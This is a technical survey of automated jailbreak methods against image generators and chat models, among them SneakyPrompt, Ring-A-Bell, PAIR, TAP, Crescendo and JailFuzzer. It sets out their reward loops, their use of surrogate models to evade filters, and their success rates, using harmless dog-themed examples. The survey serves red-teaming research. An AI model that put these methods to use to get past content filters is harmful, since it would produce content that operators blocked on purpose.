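SneakyPrompt starts by finding the words to replace. It looks them up in a list of sensitive words or, if none match, removes each word in turn and checks how far a text classifier's score falls. A small neural network then picks replacement fragments one at a time, and the program sends the new prompt to the service. The result earns a reward $R$:

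$$R = \begin{cases} \cos(M(x),\, x_{sen}) & \text{if the service returns a picture} \\ -\dfrac{q}{10\,Q} & \text{if the filter blocks the prompt} \end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is the number of the current attempt, $Q$ is the query limit of 60, and the cosine is the CLIP similarity from the first section. The reward is $-0.01$ for a refusal on the sixth attempt, $-0.1$ for a refusal on the sixtieth, and nearly $0.3$ for a faithful picture.

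This is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. After each attempt, the program adjusts the network to reduce the loss $-R \ln p$, where $R$ is the reward and $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the fragments it chose. This raises $p$ when $R$ is positive and lowers it when $R$ is negative. Because the penalties are small, a refusal changes the network less than a good picture does. The program stops when a picture is close enough to the original prompt. After a run of refusals, it replaces one more word.

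The image service needs no memory, because the program stores what it has learned in the weights of its own network, which are a form of attacker memory. Iterative refinement against a stateless target therefore already existed in 2023. It used much less information than a conversation would provide, since the network receives only one number per request, with no explanation of why a prompt failed.

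It is less clear how much the network learns. Against Stable Diffusion's own filter, SneakyPrompt needed 9.5 queries on average, which allows for only about ten adjustments. A greedy search needed 189 queries, a beam search (which keeps several candidates at each step) needed 405, and brute force needed 1,094. Yang and colleagues attribute SneakyPrompt's lower query count to both early stopping and reinforcement learning, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Their brute-force search collects candidates and returns the most similar one, instead of stopping at the first that is good enough. Comparing SneakyPrompt with a random search that uses the same stopping rules would be a fairer test of how much the learning helps.

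### The dog-and-cat test and the other results

Yang and colleagues included a harmless test much like this report's running example. They had ChatGPT write 100 prompts about dogs or cats and added a filter to Stable Diffusion that blocked any picture in which an image classifier recognised either animal. SneakyPrompt bypassed the filter 99.43% of the time, with about 17 queries on average. The table lists this result alongside their others, from the preprint of May 2023. The last column shows how often a successful prompt worked again when they sent it with fresh random noise.

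| Filter | Bypass rate | Average queries | Bypass rate on re-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 100% | 2.3 | 100% |
| Trained text classifier | 78.8% | 19.7 | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion's own output filter | 100% | 9.5 | 69.4% |
| Image classifier | 100% | 17.2 | 71.5% |
| Classifier using CLIP image embeddings | 100% | 22.3 | 69.7% |
| Dog-and-cat image classifier | 99.4% | 17.3 | 59.3% |
| DALL·E 2 with its own safeguards | 57.2% | 24.5 | 100% |

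In the re-use column, a prompt that passes a text filter once keeps passing, because the filter always returns the same result for the same words. An output filter checks a new image on each run, so it blocks some re-used prompts. DALL·E 2 shows the same pattern as the text filters, which suggests that it blocked prompts mainly on their wording, although Yang and colleagues treat its safeguards as unknown.

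These are bypass rates, and no judge confirmed what the pictures contained. In the dog-and-cat test, a picture counted as a success only if a classifier trained on animals found no dog or cat in it, so the animal may really be hard to recognise in some of the successes. For the other filters on Stable Diffusion, the average cosine similarity between the pictures and the original prompt was 0.27 to 0.29, close to the 0.298 for pictures generated from the original prompts with the filter removed, but this doesn't establish whether the forbidden part survived.

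### Gradients, concept vectors and queries

Other token attacks of the period needed different kinds of access. The most demanding was Prompting4Debugging, which Hsu and colleagues describe in setting out their own method. It requires two complete image models: an ordinary one, and one that its developers have altered to avoid forbidden content. The program gives both models the same half-finished, noisy picture $z_t$ and compares the noise that each predicts:

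$$L = \lVert \epsilon(z_t,\, x_{sen}) - \epsilon'(z_t,\, x_{adv}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the ordinary model's prediction for the forbidden prompt, and $\epsilon'$ is the altered model's prediction for the adversarial prompt. If the two match, the altered model is moving toward the forbidden picture. The program reduces the loss $L$ by following its gradient, which shows how a small change in each part of the prompt's embedding would change the loss. This requires access to the model's weights, so the method suits developers testing their own model but cannot be used against a closed service.

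MMA-Diffusion also follows gradients, but papers describe the access it needs differently. *Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* classes it as an attack on a model whose internals are open. *GuardPaint* (2026), which proposes a defence, lists it among attacks that need no knowledge of the target's parameters and describes it as guided by CLIP offline. These descriptions can both be right if the gradients come from a text encoder, which an attacker can download and run without using the rest of the service.

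Ring-A-Bell does without gradients from the target and, in principle, without queries. Hsu and colleagues collect pairs of prompts that differ only in the forbidden concept. For the dog service, one prompt in a pair might describe a porch with a dog and the other the same porch without one. With $f$ for the text encoder, they subtract the embeddings in each pair and average the differences:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left( f(P_i^{\text{dog}}) - f(P_i^{\text{no dog}}) \right)$$

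The porches, gardens and sofas largely cancel out, which leaves a direction that stands for "dog". They add a multiple $\eta$ of this concept vector to the embedding of an ordinary prompt $P$ and look for the token string whose embedding is nearest to the sum:

$$\min_x \ \lVert f(x) - (f(P) + \eta\,\hat{c}) \rVert^2$$

A genetic algorithm does the searching. It keeps a population of strings, combines and mutates them, and retains the best.

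Ring-A-Bell worked well against models altered to forget a concept. On one such model, Erased Stable Diffusion, it raised the share of pictures containing nudity from 12.6% with the original prompts to 35.8%. On the strictest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, the share rose from 2.1% to 42.1%. The gains for violence were smaller, from 42.4% to 54.0% on the first model and from 16.0% to 19.2% on the second. Concept removal had evidently weakened the link between ordinary words and the forbidden pictures without removing the models' ability to draw them.

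The commercial image generators Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and Gen-2 blocked nearly all the prompts for nudity until the testers changed sensitive words. To get the intended content, the testers needed an average of about 37 token changes per prompt on Midjourney and 45 on DALL·E 2, but only 1.3 on a hosted version of Stable Diffusion XL. The program prepared its prompts offline, but people then had to adapt them to these services by trial and error.

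### Practising on a substitute

All these methods rely on a surrogate, a model that the attacker controls and that resembles the target. The attacker can query it without limit and without risking an account ban, then try the resulting prompts on the real service. A prompt that works on both has transferred. Transfer is plausible because many image models use the same text encoder or closely related ones.

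SneakyPrompt needs only a surrogate text encoder, which doesn't have to match the target's. Yang and colleagues compared the encoder that Stable Diffusion uses with a different one. The bypass rate was 100% with both and the number of queries hardly changed, though the matching encoder gave pictures closer to the originals. In another variant, the program compared the embeddings of the original and altered prompts on the attacker's machine, and contacted the service only to check whether a promising string passed. This cut the average number of queries from 9.5 to 2.2, with a bypass rate of 96.4% but less faithful pictures. Most of the search can therefore happen where the service's operator can't see it. *Mind the Gap* screens prompts against surrogates without querying the target, and reports that the prompts remained effective on OpenAI's GPT-image-2.

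However, transfer can fail. In *AutoPrompt*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took prompts that succeeded against one protected model and tried them on three others. Between 40% and 73% of the prompts transferred among three models whose defences did not change the text encoder, but only about 10% to 11% of these prompts worked on AdvUnlearn, whose developers had retrained the text encoder.

Prompts developed against AdvUnlearn worked on the other three models 64% to 77% of the time, which suggests that transfer doesn't require a shared encoder. It seems more likely that AdvUnlearn is a harder target, and that prompts strong enough to bypass it also bypass weaker defences. For a tester who can develop prompts against only one model, the best-defended one available is probably the best choice.

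### Gibberish is easy to notice

The main weakness of these early attacks is that their prompts look odd. A standard measure of oddness is perplexity, which shows how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_n$,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left( -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}) \right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 40, the perplexity is 40. A nonsense string in the middle of a sentence gets a tiny probability, which raises the perplexity sharply.

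Dong and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. SneakyPrompt's prompts averaged between 338 and 1,147, depending on the filter and image model, and Ring-A-Bell's between 4,985 and 87,553. The fluent prompts from their own program, JailFuzzer, averaged between 28 and 39, and DACA's between 38 and 80. A filter that rejected every prompt above 200, for example, would probably catch most of SneakyPrompt's output and let fluent sentences through.

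The effect on ordinary users is harder to estimate, because the low figures come from sentences written by language models. People often type lists of keywords into image services, and these may also have high perplexity. An operator would have to measure false alarms on real traffic before choosing a threshold. Yang and colleagues suggested a simpler check, rejecting words that appear in no dictionary, which would also reject rare names and misspellings. They expected that later attacks could evade it by using only real words.

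### Searches from 2025 and 2026

AutoPrompt, an attack by Liu and colleagues, trains a language model to write a short, readable ending for a harmless prompt. Training alternates between two stages. The first builds endings token by token and keeps those whose pictures most resemble a set of forbidden images and words, while penalizing high perplexity and blocklisted words. The second trains the language model on the best endings found so far. The model's weights then serve as the attacker's memory, and the trained model can write endings for new prompts without another search.

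AutoPrompt's prompts had an average perplexity of 167 when measured with a newer language model, compared with 4,599 for Prompting4Debugging and 11,646 for Ring-A-Bell. Liu and colleagues tested nudity and violence on four protected models behind a blocklist. AutoPrompt had the highest success rate in five of the eight tests, and Prompting4Debugging in the other three. On Erased Stable Diffusion, AutoPrompt produced nudity for 61.5% of prompts, but adding a fixed phrase to every prompt, without any search, produced it for 32%. The task is also easier than SneakyPrompt's in one respect, because any forbidden picture counts and the program doesn't have to preserve a particular scene.

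*Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search*, or TCBS, keeps the original task and changes where the program searches. SneakyPrompt's solutions tended to end up just past the filter's boundary, and TCBS concentrates on that area from the start. It evolves a population of prompts by swapping tokens for similar ones, and gives a further round of changes to candidates that only just fail. For Stable Diffusion's output filter, it measures how badly a picture fails by adding up the amounts by which its cosines exceed the 17 thresholds:

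$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{17} \max\left(\cos(u, c_i) - t_i,\ 0\right)$$

The program ranks candidates first by whether they pass the image filter, then by whether they pass the text filter, and last by how faithful the picture is.

A real service would not reveal this score, and TCBS can compute it only because the filter's code is public. Against a closed service, the method has to rely on transfer or on plain refusals.

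The tests used 200 prompts and Stable Diffusion with filters on both text and images. An image classifier called Q16 judged whether each attack succeeded. With the weaker of two text filters, 52.5% of TCBS's prompts produced at least one forbidden picture in four tries, and 22.0% did so in a single try. With the stricter text filter, these success rates were 29.5% and 13.5%. A second automatic judge gave a rate of 31.0% instead of 52.5% for four tries with the weaker filter. When the program ignored the text filter during the search, the four-try rate with the stricter filter fell from 29.5% to 13.5%, so feedback from the filters helped. But TCBS needed 532 queries per attack on average, which would cost about $13 at the 2.5 cents per image quoted in the first section.

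SneakyPrompt looked less effective in the same tests. It succeeded with 10.0% of prompts against the stricter text filter and 38.5% against the weaker one, in four tries each. Prompts from I2P, a public collection of human-written prompts, succeeded at rates of 19.5% and 40.0% without any search. The I2P prompts didn't have to reproduce a particular scene, so the comparison isn't strict, but it shows how much forbidden content these systems produced without a sophisticated attack.

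Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, stopped searching for individual prompts. They build one probability distribution over prompts around the forbidden request, $N_t$, and another around a version without the forbidden words, $N_c$. The program then samples from a mixture of the two:

$$p_\alpha = \alpha N_t + (1-\alpha) N_c$$

A prompt gets no reward if a filter blocks it. Otherwise, its reward depends on a detector's harm score for the picture. The program uses these rewards to adjust $\alpha$, a single number that controls how much a prompt is changed. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 43.15% of JANUS's prompts succeeded at least once in eight images, compared with 25.30% for the best earlier method in the test. With a single image, 12.4% succeeded, so much of the 43.15% comes from repeated generation. A version with only one distribution reached 26.9% in eight images.

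JANUS succeeded with 3.39% of prompts on DALL·E 3 and 2.59% on Midjourney. (Zheng and colleagues give 6.20% for Midjourney in their text, but that figure counts only prompts that had already passed the text filter.) TCBS reports 73.3% on DALL·E 3. Attack quality is unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups also ran SneakyPrompt on DALL·E 3, and it scored 73.3% in one study and 0.72% in the other.

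The two groups used different prompts and judges. The TCBS test used 30 prompts on six themes, including politics and violence, with Q16 as the judge, and the I2P prompts scored 60.0% even without a search. Zheng and colleagues used 200 prompts from Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and a detector trained to recognise not-safe-for-work images. Their prompts were probably more sexual, and Deng and Chen had already found DALL·E 3 much stricter about erotic content than about crime. OpenAI may also have changed the service between the tests. A success rate on DALL·E 3 therefore means little without knowing what the prompts were about and how the images were judged.

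## PAIR and Crescendo, two kinds of multi-turn attack on chat models

A token search gets one number back from each request. An attacker who targets a chat model gets whole sentences, and even a refusal can show which part of the request caused it. PAIR and Crescendo both use these replies over many turns. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) classes both as multi-turn attacks, but groups PAIR with the iterative attacks, which only keep track of earlier attempts at the same request, while Crescendo exploits the meaning of the conversation itself. In the terms of the first section, PAIR is iterative refinement and Crescendo is escalation, and only escalation needs a target that retains earlier turns.

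### PAIR's loop

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. It sets one language model, the attacker, against another, the target, and uses a third program as the judge. Suppose an operator forbids its chat model to give advice about dogs, and a tester wants to know whether it will still explain how to groom a spaniel. The attacker proposes a prompt $P$, and the target gives a reply $R$. The judge examines both and returns a score $S$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. After a failure, the attacker receives all three, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and proposes a new prompt. At step $t$:

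$$P_t \sim q_A(C_{t-1}), \qquad R_t \sim q_T(P_t), \qquad S_t = \text{JUDGE}(P_t, R_t)$$

$$C_t = C_{t-1} + [P_t, R_t, S_t]$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_T$ are the distributions from which the attacker and the target draw their texts, and $C_t$ is the record of everything up to step $t$. Only the attacker's formula includes $C_t$, which serves as the attacker's memory. Chao and colleagues write that the target "responds without context or history". Each prompt starts a new conversation with the target, so PAIR already used its chat model as a stateless target.

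In PAIR, only the attacker model has a conversation in its context, although Chao and colleagues describe the procedure as a conversational back-and-forth. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), which compares several attacks, counts PAIR as single-turn because its history "remains invisible to the target model". Chao and colleagues list multi-turn conversations as future work.

PAIR normally runs 30 of these loops in parallel, each with at most 3 steps, so it sends at most 90 queries per forbidden request. Chao and colleagues tested it on 100 such requests. It succeeded on 88% of them against Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, and needed an average of 10 queries per success. It succeeded on 73% against Gemini Pro, 48% against GPT-4 (at 23.7 queries per success), 4% against Llama 2, and 0% against Claude 2.

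GCG, by contrast, is a token search that needs the target's weights. It used about 256,000 queries per request on Vicuna and succeeded on 56% of requests. A perplexity filter like those in the previous section cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna to 3% but PAIR's only to 81%, because PAIR writes ordinary sentences.

PAIR's true success rates were probably higher than reported, because the judge was strict. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 answers. They chose the classifier Llama Guard, which wrongly labeled 7% of the failures as successes but missed 47% of the successes. GPT-4's labels matched the experts' more often, but it wrongly labeled 16% of the failures as successes.

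### Refinement or fresh starts

Chao and colleagues chose thirty loops of three steps each, favoring breadth over depth, because successes were most likely at the first or second query and further steps brought diminishing returns. With more than 50 steps, results got worse because the attacker started repeating itself.

The opening prompt of each loop can't use any feedback. If each one had, say, a 7% chance of success and the attempts were independent, thirty of them would produce at least one success about 89% of the time. PAIR's success rate alone therefore doesn't show how much the feedback helps. Measuring that would require a comparison with an equal number of fresh prompts from the same attacker.

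PAIR's success rate also depends on the instructions given to the attacker model. In one test by Chao and colleagues, removing the example prompts from these instructions lowered the success rate on Vicuna from 93% to 76%, while removing the written assessment of each attempt lowered it only to 87%. They wrote the instructions in three versions, based on role-play, logical appeal and the endorsement of an authority. The role-play version alone produced 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna. PAIR's best results on chat models therefore depend heavily on a persona or a story.

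### What TAP adds

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turns PAIR's single chain into a tree. At each step of its method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), the attacker writes several variations of every prompt it has kept. An evaluator model discards those that no longer ask for the same thing. TAP sends the rest to the target, scores the replies, and keeps only the highest-scoring prompts for the next step. PAIR is the special case with one variation and no pruning. In both methods, the target receives each prompt by itself.

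Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 forbidden requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

| Target | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60%, 39.6 queries | 90%, 28.8 queries |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44%, 47.1 queries | 84%, 22.5 queries |
| GPT-4o | 78%, 40.3 queries | 94%, 16.2 queries |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24%, 55.0 queries | 60%, 116.2 queries |
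| Llama 2 (7B) | 0%, 60.0 queries | 4%, 66.4 queries |

These averages include failed attempts, so they are not comparable with the queries per success that Chao and colleagues report. TAP succeeded more often than PAIR on GPT-4, its successors and Claude 3 Opus. It needed fewer queries than PAIR on the GPT-4 models but about twice as many on Claude 3 Opus.

Mehrotra and colleagues then removed each part in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even with repeated runs to make up for the smaller search. Without the off-topic check, it fell only to 72%, but the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Mehrotra and colleagues explain that success fell even though this version sends more prompts because off-topic prompts can fill all the places that TAP keeps for the next step, displacing useful ones.

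The off-topic check should be at least as useful with images, because it guards against semantic drift. It also runs entirely on the attacker's side, so it needs nothing from the target.

### How current chat models fare

Recent models resist these methods much better, but not completely. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three of Anthropic's models and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed. TAP succeeded with 8.5% of 7,826 forbidden requests on Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Fable 5 and 8.8% on Fable 5.1. PAIR succeeded with 7.7% on Opus 4.8 and 4.7% on Fable 5, but neither run covered all the topics, and Franco abandoned the run on Fable 5.1 because of its cost. The requests, budgets and judges differ from those of 2023 and 2024, so the size of the improvement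 is uncertain. The attacking model also changed before the tests of Fable 5.1, so the comparison between the two Fable models is less reliable.

Again the successes came early. On both Fable models, more than half of TAP's came at the first of three steps.

Franco also tried one-shot persuasion, which rewrites a request once and uses no feedback. It succeeded with 7.6% of requests on Fable 5.1, nearly as many as the TAP tree search. On Fable 5 it succeeded with only 0.4%, while TAP succeeded with about twelve times as many. So the value of a search seems to vary greatly between targets. The gap on Fable 5 doesn't measure the value of feedback alone, because TAP also sends more prompts.

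Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of the prompts in these two campaigns, which gives the attacker about as little to work with as a blocked image does. Among the prompts the models answered, TAP's rates were much closer together, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Much of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 against TAP therefore came from not answering.

### Crescendo builds on the target's own replies

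Russinovich, Salem and Eldan developed Crescendo at Microsoft and described it in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The attack begins with a harmless question near the forbidden subject. Each later message asks for a little more and refers to something in the target's last reply. With the chat model that must not discuss dogs, a user might start with the history of household animals, pick an animal from the model's list, and work towards the care of its coat. None of these messages needs to contain the word "dog", because the model has already supplied it.

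The target can follow such references only if it has session memory. In PAIR, the target's history is empty at every step.

Russinovich and colleagues automated the attack in a program called Crescendomation, which keeps separate histories for the target and the attacker. The target's history holds the conversation, and the attacker's holds every question, a summary of the replies and the judge's scores. When the target refuses, the program deletes the question from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's, marked as refused, and tries another. The target's context then contains no refusals, while the attacker can still learn from them.

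Crescendo also includes some refinement, since the program may rewrite a step several times before the target accepts it. How much this helps depends on the task. Against GPT-4, requests for one kind of political misinformation succeeded every time even without retries, while a request for an extremist manifesto was difficult without them. Longer conversations partly made up for the lack of retries.

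### A foot in the door

Russinovich and colleagues compare Crescendo with the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one, perhaps to stay consistent with themselves. Crescendo works on a language model because the model tends to continue the pattern of the text in its context, and gives particular weight to recent text and to text it has produced itself.

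The Crescendo paper tests the attack on Llama 2 with a mild goal, getting the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The first of three messages introduces the subject broadly, the second turns to the particular word, and the third asks for the paragraph but calls the word "it". Llama 2 usually begins a refusal with "I" and an acceptance with "Sure", so the paper uses the probabilities of these opening words to estimate how likely the model is to comply.

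| Messages sent | Estimated chance of compliance with the last one |
|---|---|
| Narrow | 36.2% |
| Broad, narrow | 99.99% |
| Narrow, final | 17.3% |
| Broad, narrow, final | 99.9% |
| Broad, narrow, final with the word named | below 1% |

Skipping the broad message made both later messages much less likely to succeed. In the bottom row, the full history was present but didn't help once the final message stated its goal. So this attack needs both the earlier turns and a last message vague enough to depend on them. Such a message is useless against an image generator without memory, because a request to draw "it" doesn't specify which animal to draw.

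This was one sequence on one model, and the first word of a reply is only a proxy for its content. Another test on the same sequence supports the same conclusion. Russinovich and colleagues gave the model its own previous answer one sentence at a time, and the probability of compliance generally rose with each addition. That probability still reached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence. The accumulated text seems to matter more than any single phrase.

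Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for the effect inside a model. They used Llama 3 and a version of it hardened with "circuit breakers", a form of training that disrupts the model's internal activity when it begins to produce harmful text. In earlier tests, single-turn attacks succeeded against the hardened model 3.8% of the time on average. Crescendo succeeded against it in 54.2% of attempts, compared with 64.2% against the ordinary version.

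Bullwinkel and colleagues then took five successful conversations and fed the same final answer back to the models with different numbers of earlier turns before it. A classifier, trained on the models' internal activity during single-turn exchanges, marked each token of the answer as harmful or benign. It usually marked many more tokens as harmful with only the last turn than with two turns, and the share tended to fall further as the history grew. The answer was the same each time, so the history must have caused the change. They caution that the classifier may be picking up some difference other than harmfulness.

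Putting the whole history into one user prompt had nearly the same effect as a real conversation (see the later section on one-prompt Crescendo). But in this experiment, the attacker already had the target's replies from a real conversation to copy into the prompt.

Some successes in multi-turn attacks don't depend on the earlier turns. Russinovich and colleagues list the fewest turns Crescendomation needed for each of 15 tasks on five models. It succeeded in 72 of these 75 combinations, and in 13 of them the shortest success took a single turn, with no history to build on. *ADVERSA* (2026) shows the same thing on newer models. It ran five conversations each with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four of the fifteen attacks succeeded, three in the first round and one in the second. Showing that an escalation works therefore also requires sending its last message alone, to see whether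 the earlier ones were necessary.

### Crescendo compared with PAIR

Russinovich and colleagues ran both attacks ten times on each of 50 forbidden requests, with GPT-4 as the attacker and the judge. On GPT-4, Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of runs and PAIR in 40.0%. On Gemini Pro, the figures were 82.6% and 33.0%. Crescendo succeeded in at least one of the ten runs for 98% of requests on GPT-4 and 100% on Gemini Pro, compared with 76% and 80% for PAIR.

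The abstract reports that Crescendo outperformed rival methods on GPT-4 by 29–61%. Each percentage is the gap divided by Crescendo's own success rate. Crescendo's lead over PAIR, the rival with the highest average success rate on GPT-4, was about 16 percentage points.

PAIR's two scores on GPT-4 also show that its repeated runs are not independent. Ten independent runs, each with a 40% chance of success, would almost always include a success, but PAIR failed all ten times on about a quarter of the requests. Some requests evidently resist PAIR no matter how many times it is run, and Crescendo succeeded on nearly all of these. This is reasonable evidence that Crescendo's use of conversation helps in a way that more attempts with PAIR would not.

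The comparison may still be a little unfair to PAIR. Chao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, which has strong safety training, was a worse attacker than two less restricted open models, and GPT-4 may have the same weakness. Crescendo also used GPT-4 as its attacker, but Crescendo's questions look harmless, so GPT-4 was probably less likely to refuse to write them.

PAIR's success rate on "GPT-4" was 48% in tests by Chao and colleagues, 60% in tests by Mehrotra and colleagues, and 40% per run here. The tests used different model versions, requests, attackers and judges. As with DALL·E 3 in the previous section, the success rate depends on more than the named target.

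*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing conversational attacks, tried to remove some of these differences. It gave five attacks the same limit of 10 interactions per request and counted a success only when three automatic judges agreed. Crescendo then succeeded with 67.3% of 159 requests on GPT-4o but only 18.3% on GPT-5. It was the best of the five on three of the four targets. The choice of judges greatly affected the results for some of the other attacks. With a generous budget, the success rate of Chain of Attack, another escalation method, fell from 81.1% to 20.8% on GPT-5 when all three judges had to agree. The comparison did not include PAIR, so it doesn't show which of the two attacks works better on newer models.

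In the same tests, replacing Crescendo's prompt-writing component with those of the other attacks lowered its success rate substantially, while changing the retry rules had less effect. The two strongest attacks both write each message after reading the target's latest reply, while most of the others plan their messages in advance. If that is why they are stronger, both the content of the replies and the target's memory of them are important.

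### Pictures from a chat window

Russinovich and colleagues also used Crescendo to get forbidden pictures from ChatGPT and Gemini. They first ran the attack in text until the model had written what they wanted, then asked it for an image to go with the text. Sometimes they adjusted this request to improve the picture. They report that the systems produced images they would have refused if asked directly.

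The target in this demonstration was a chat assistant with an image generator attached, the last of the hard cases in the first section, so this is not clearly a transfer to text-to-image systems. The demonstration consists of selected pictures without a success rate, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

Sending the assistant's final prompt to the image generator as a first request would have been a simple and more informative follow-up for our purposes. If the prompt still produced the forbidden picture, the conversation would have served only to find a good prompt that anyone could reuse. If the generator refused or drew something harmless, the original picture must have depended on more than the prompt.

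In the text experiments, Crescendo got Gemini Pro to write the forbidden answer for two tasks, but a filter on the service's output then blocked it. Such a filter checks the finished output regardless of the conversation that led to it, so building up to a picture gradually shouldn't help it get past an image service's output filter either.

Russinovich and colleagues anticipate the main limit on transfer, writing that systems without a history feature "may inherently have more resilience" against Crescendo. They add that chat products need to keep a history. They did not test a system without one.

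### A prediction for image generators

The loop behind PAIR has already worked on image generators for a harmless purpose. *Automated Black-box Prompt Engineering for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (He, Robey and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to find a prompt that reproduces a given picture. Three of the researchers also worked on PAIR. In their program, PRISM, a model that can read images proposes a prompt, the generator draws it, and a judge scores how closely the result resembles the original. The proposing model receives the earlier prompts, pictures and scores, while the generator receives only the new prompt.

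This loop slightly improved the average similarity between the new picture and the original, from 0.756 when GPT-4V wrote a prompt directly to 0.776 with PRISM. Adding parallel loops improved the results steadily, while adding steps to each loop helped less consistently, much as with PAIR. PRISM's task was easier than a jailbreak because it wasn't trying to get past a filter, so each attempt normally produced a picture it could use to improve the prompt.

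Against a stateless image generator, a program like PAIR should still work, because the attacker's side stores everything it must remember. It will probably learn less from a blocked request than from a chat model's refusal, since a black image or an error code gives little information about why the request was blocked. Its role-play should also help less, because the generator will draw the story along with the requested subject. Crescendo should fail if the attacker sends its messages as separate requests. It could work if the service keeps context between requests, or if the attacker fits the stages into one prompt.

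This prediction would be in doubt if a refinement program did no better than the same number of fresh prompts, or if an escalation's messages, sent separately to a generator with no memory, succeeded more often than its last message alone.

| Part | PAIR | Crescendo | With a stateless image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's history | Needed | Needed | Available, because the attacker keeps it |
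| Target's history | Not used | Needed | Missing |
| Informative reply | Guides the next prompt | Guides the next message and becomes part of the target's context | Partly available: a picture after a pass, very little after a block |
| Judge | Scores the text | Scores the text and detects refusals | Available, but it must be able to read images |
| Persona or story | Behind most successes on Vicuna | Small steps take its place | The prompt can include one, but it competes for space in the picture |

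## JailFuzzer and MIND, attackers that remember for a target that does not

A program that keeps its own records should be able to refine prompts against an image generator that keeps none. *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in the same year as PAIR, describes an early program of this kind. The program gives a language model an instruction and a few example prompts, and the language model writes a similar new prompt. The image model draws it, and the classifiers NudeNet and Q16 check the picture. If either classifies the picture as unsafe, the new prompt may replace one of the examples, so the list of examples serves as the attacker's memory. Against the dog-banning service, a list that began with people's guesses would gradually fill with prompts that had produced dogs.

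Mehrabi and colleagues tried several rules for replacing examples. When each success replaced the oldest example, the human-written examples eventually disappeared and the prompts could drift from the original intent. The most effective rule in most tests replaced the lowest-scoring example whenever the new prompt scored higher. On Stable Diffusion without its filter, 85.2% of the prompts written under this rule produced an unsafe picture. An older method that used feedback only once reached 33.6%. It wrote 1,000 prompts, chose examples from among the best, and wrote 1,000 more. Most of FLIRT's advantage therefore seems to come from repeating the feedback.

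These rates overstate how many weaknesses the program found, because it often repeated prompts. In one test with the output filter on, a rule reached 80.9%, but only 5.8% of its prompts were distinct. FLIRT's task was also easier than a jailbreak as defined earlier, since any unsafe picture counted. With the filter on, the best rule's rate against ordinary Stable Diffusion barely changed, at 86.3%. But the starting examples covered violence as well as sex, and the filter doesn't detect violence.

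FLIRT also worked on a text model. The only changes Mehrabi and colleagues made were new starting examples and a toxic-language classifier in place of the image classifiers. At best, 52.4% of FLIRT's prompts made GPT-Neo, an early open language model, produce toxic text, compared with 9.9% for the older method. This kind of loop can evidently work on both text and image models if the judge is changed to suit the target.

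### The parts of JailFuzzer

JailFuzzer, the program by Dong and colleagues, keeps a more detailed memory and tries to preserve the scene the user originally asked for. Its name comes from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs and watching for failures.

The program starts with a pool of forbidden prompts. It makes a few attempts at each one, records which rewordings passed and which the service blocked, and sets aside the prompts that never passed. In later rounds it retries those prompts with more results in memory.

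One agent proposes changes to the prompt using a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text. It first checks the returned picture to determine whether the service blocked the request. If it did, the agent retrieves the past successes closest in meaning to the current prompt, describes what helped them pass, and writes several candidates that take a similar approach.

A second agent, a language model, predicts which candidate prompt will work. It imitates the filter based on examples of prompts that passed or failed, and only the highest-scoring candidate goes to the service. The agent serves as a surrogate, like the models used for practice in token searches, but it learns from examples and needs no access to the filter's code.

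When the system returns an image, the program uses CLIP to compare it with the original prompt. If the similarity is too low, the agents switch from evading the filter to rewriting the prompt to recover the lost content.

Suppose the dog service has blocked "a dog asleep on a porch". The memory holds two successful prompts, one about a shepherd's helper and another about an animal fetching a stick. The first agent identifies that both describe an animal by what it does, and writes several candidates. The second agent gives a lower score to one containing "hound" because a similar prompt failed earlier. If the picture then shows a shepherd asleep on the porch instead of a dog, the next rewrite has to bring back the animal. Dong and colleagues give a similar harmless example, in which a police dog becomes the officer's "loyal companion".

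### What the memory is worth

Dong and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4, protected by its own output filter, and varied how many past successes the first agent could consult.

| Past successes consulted | Bypass rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the whole memory removed | 81.65% | 12.11 |
| A few | 100% | 7.04 |
| Twice as many | 100% | 8.31 |
| Four times as many | 50.46% | 9.85 |

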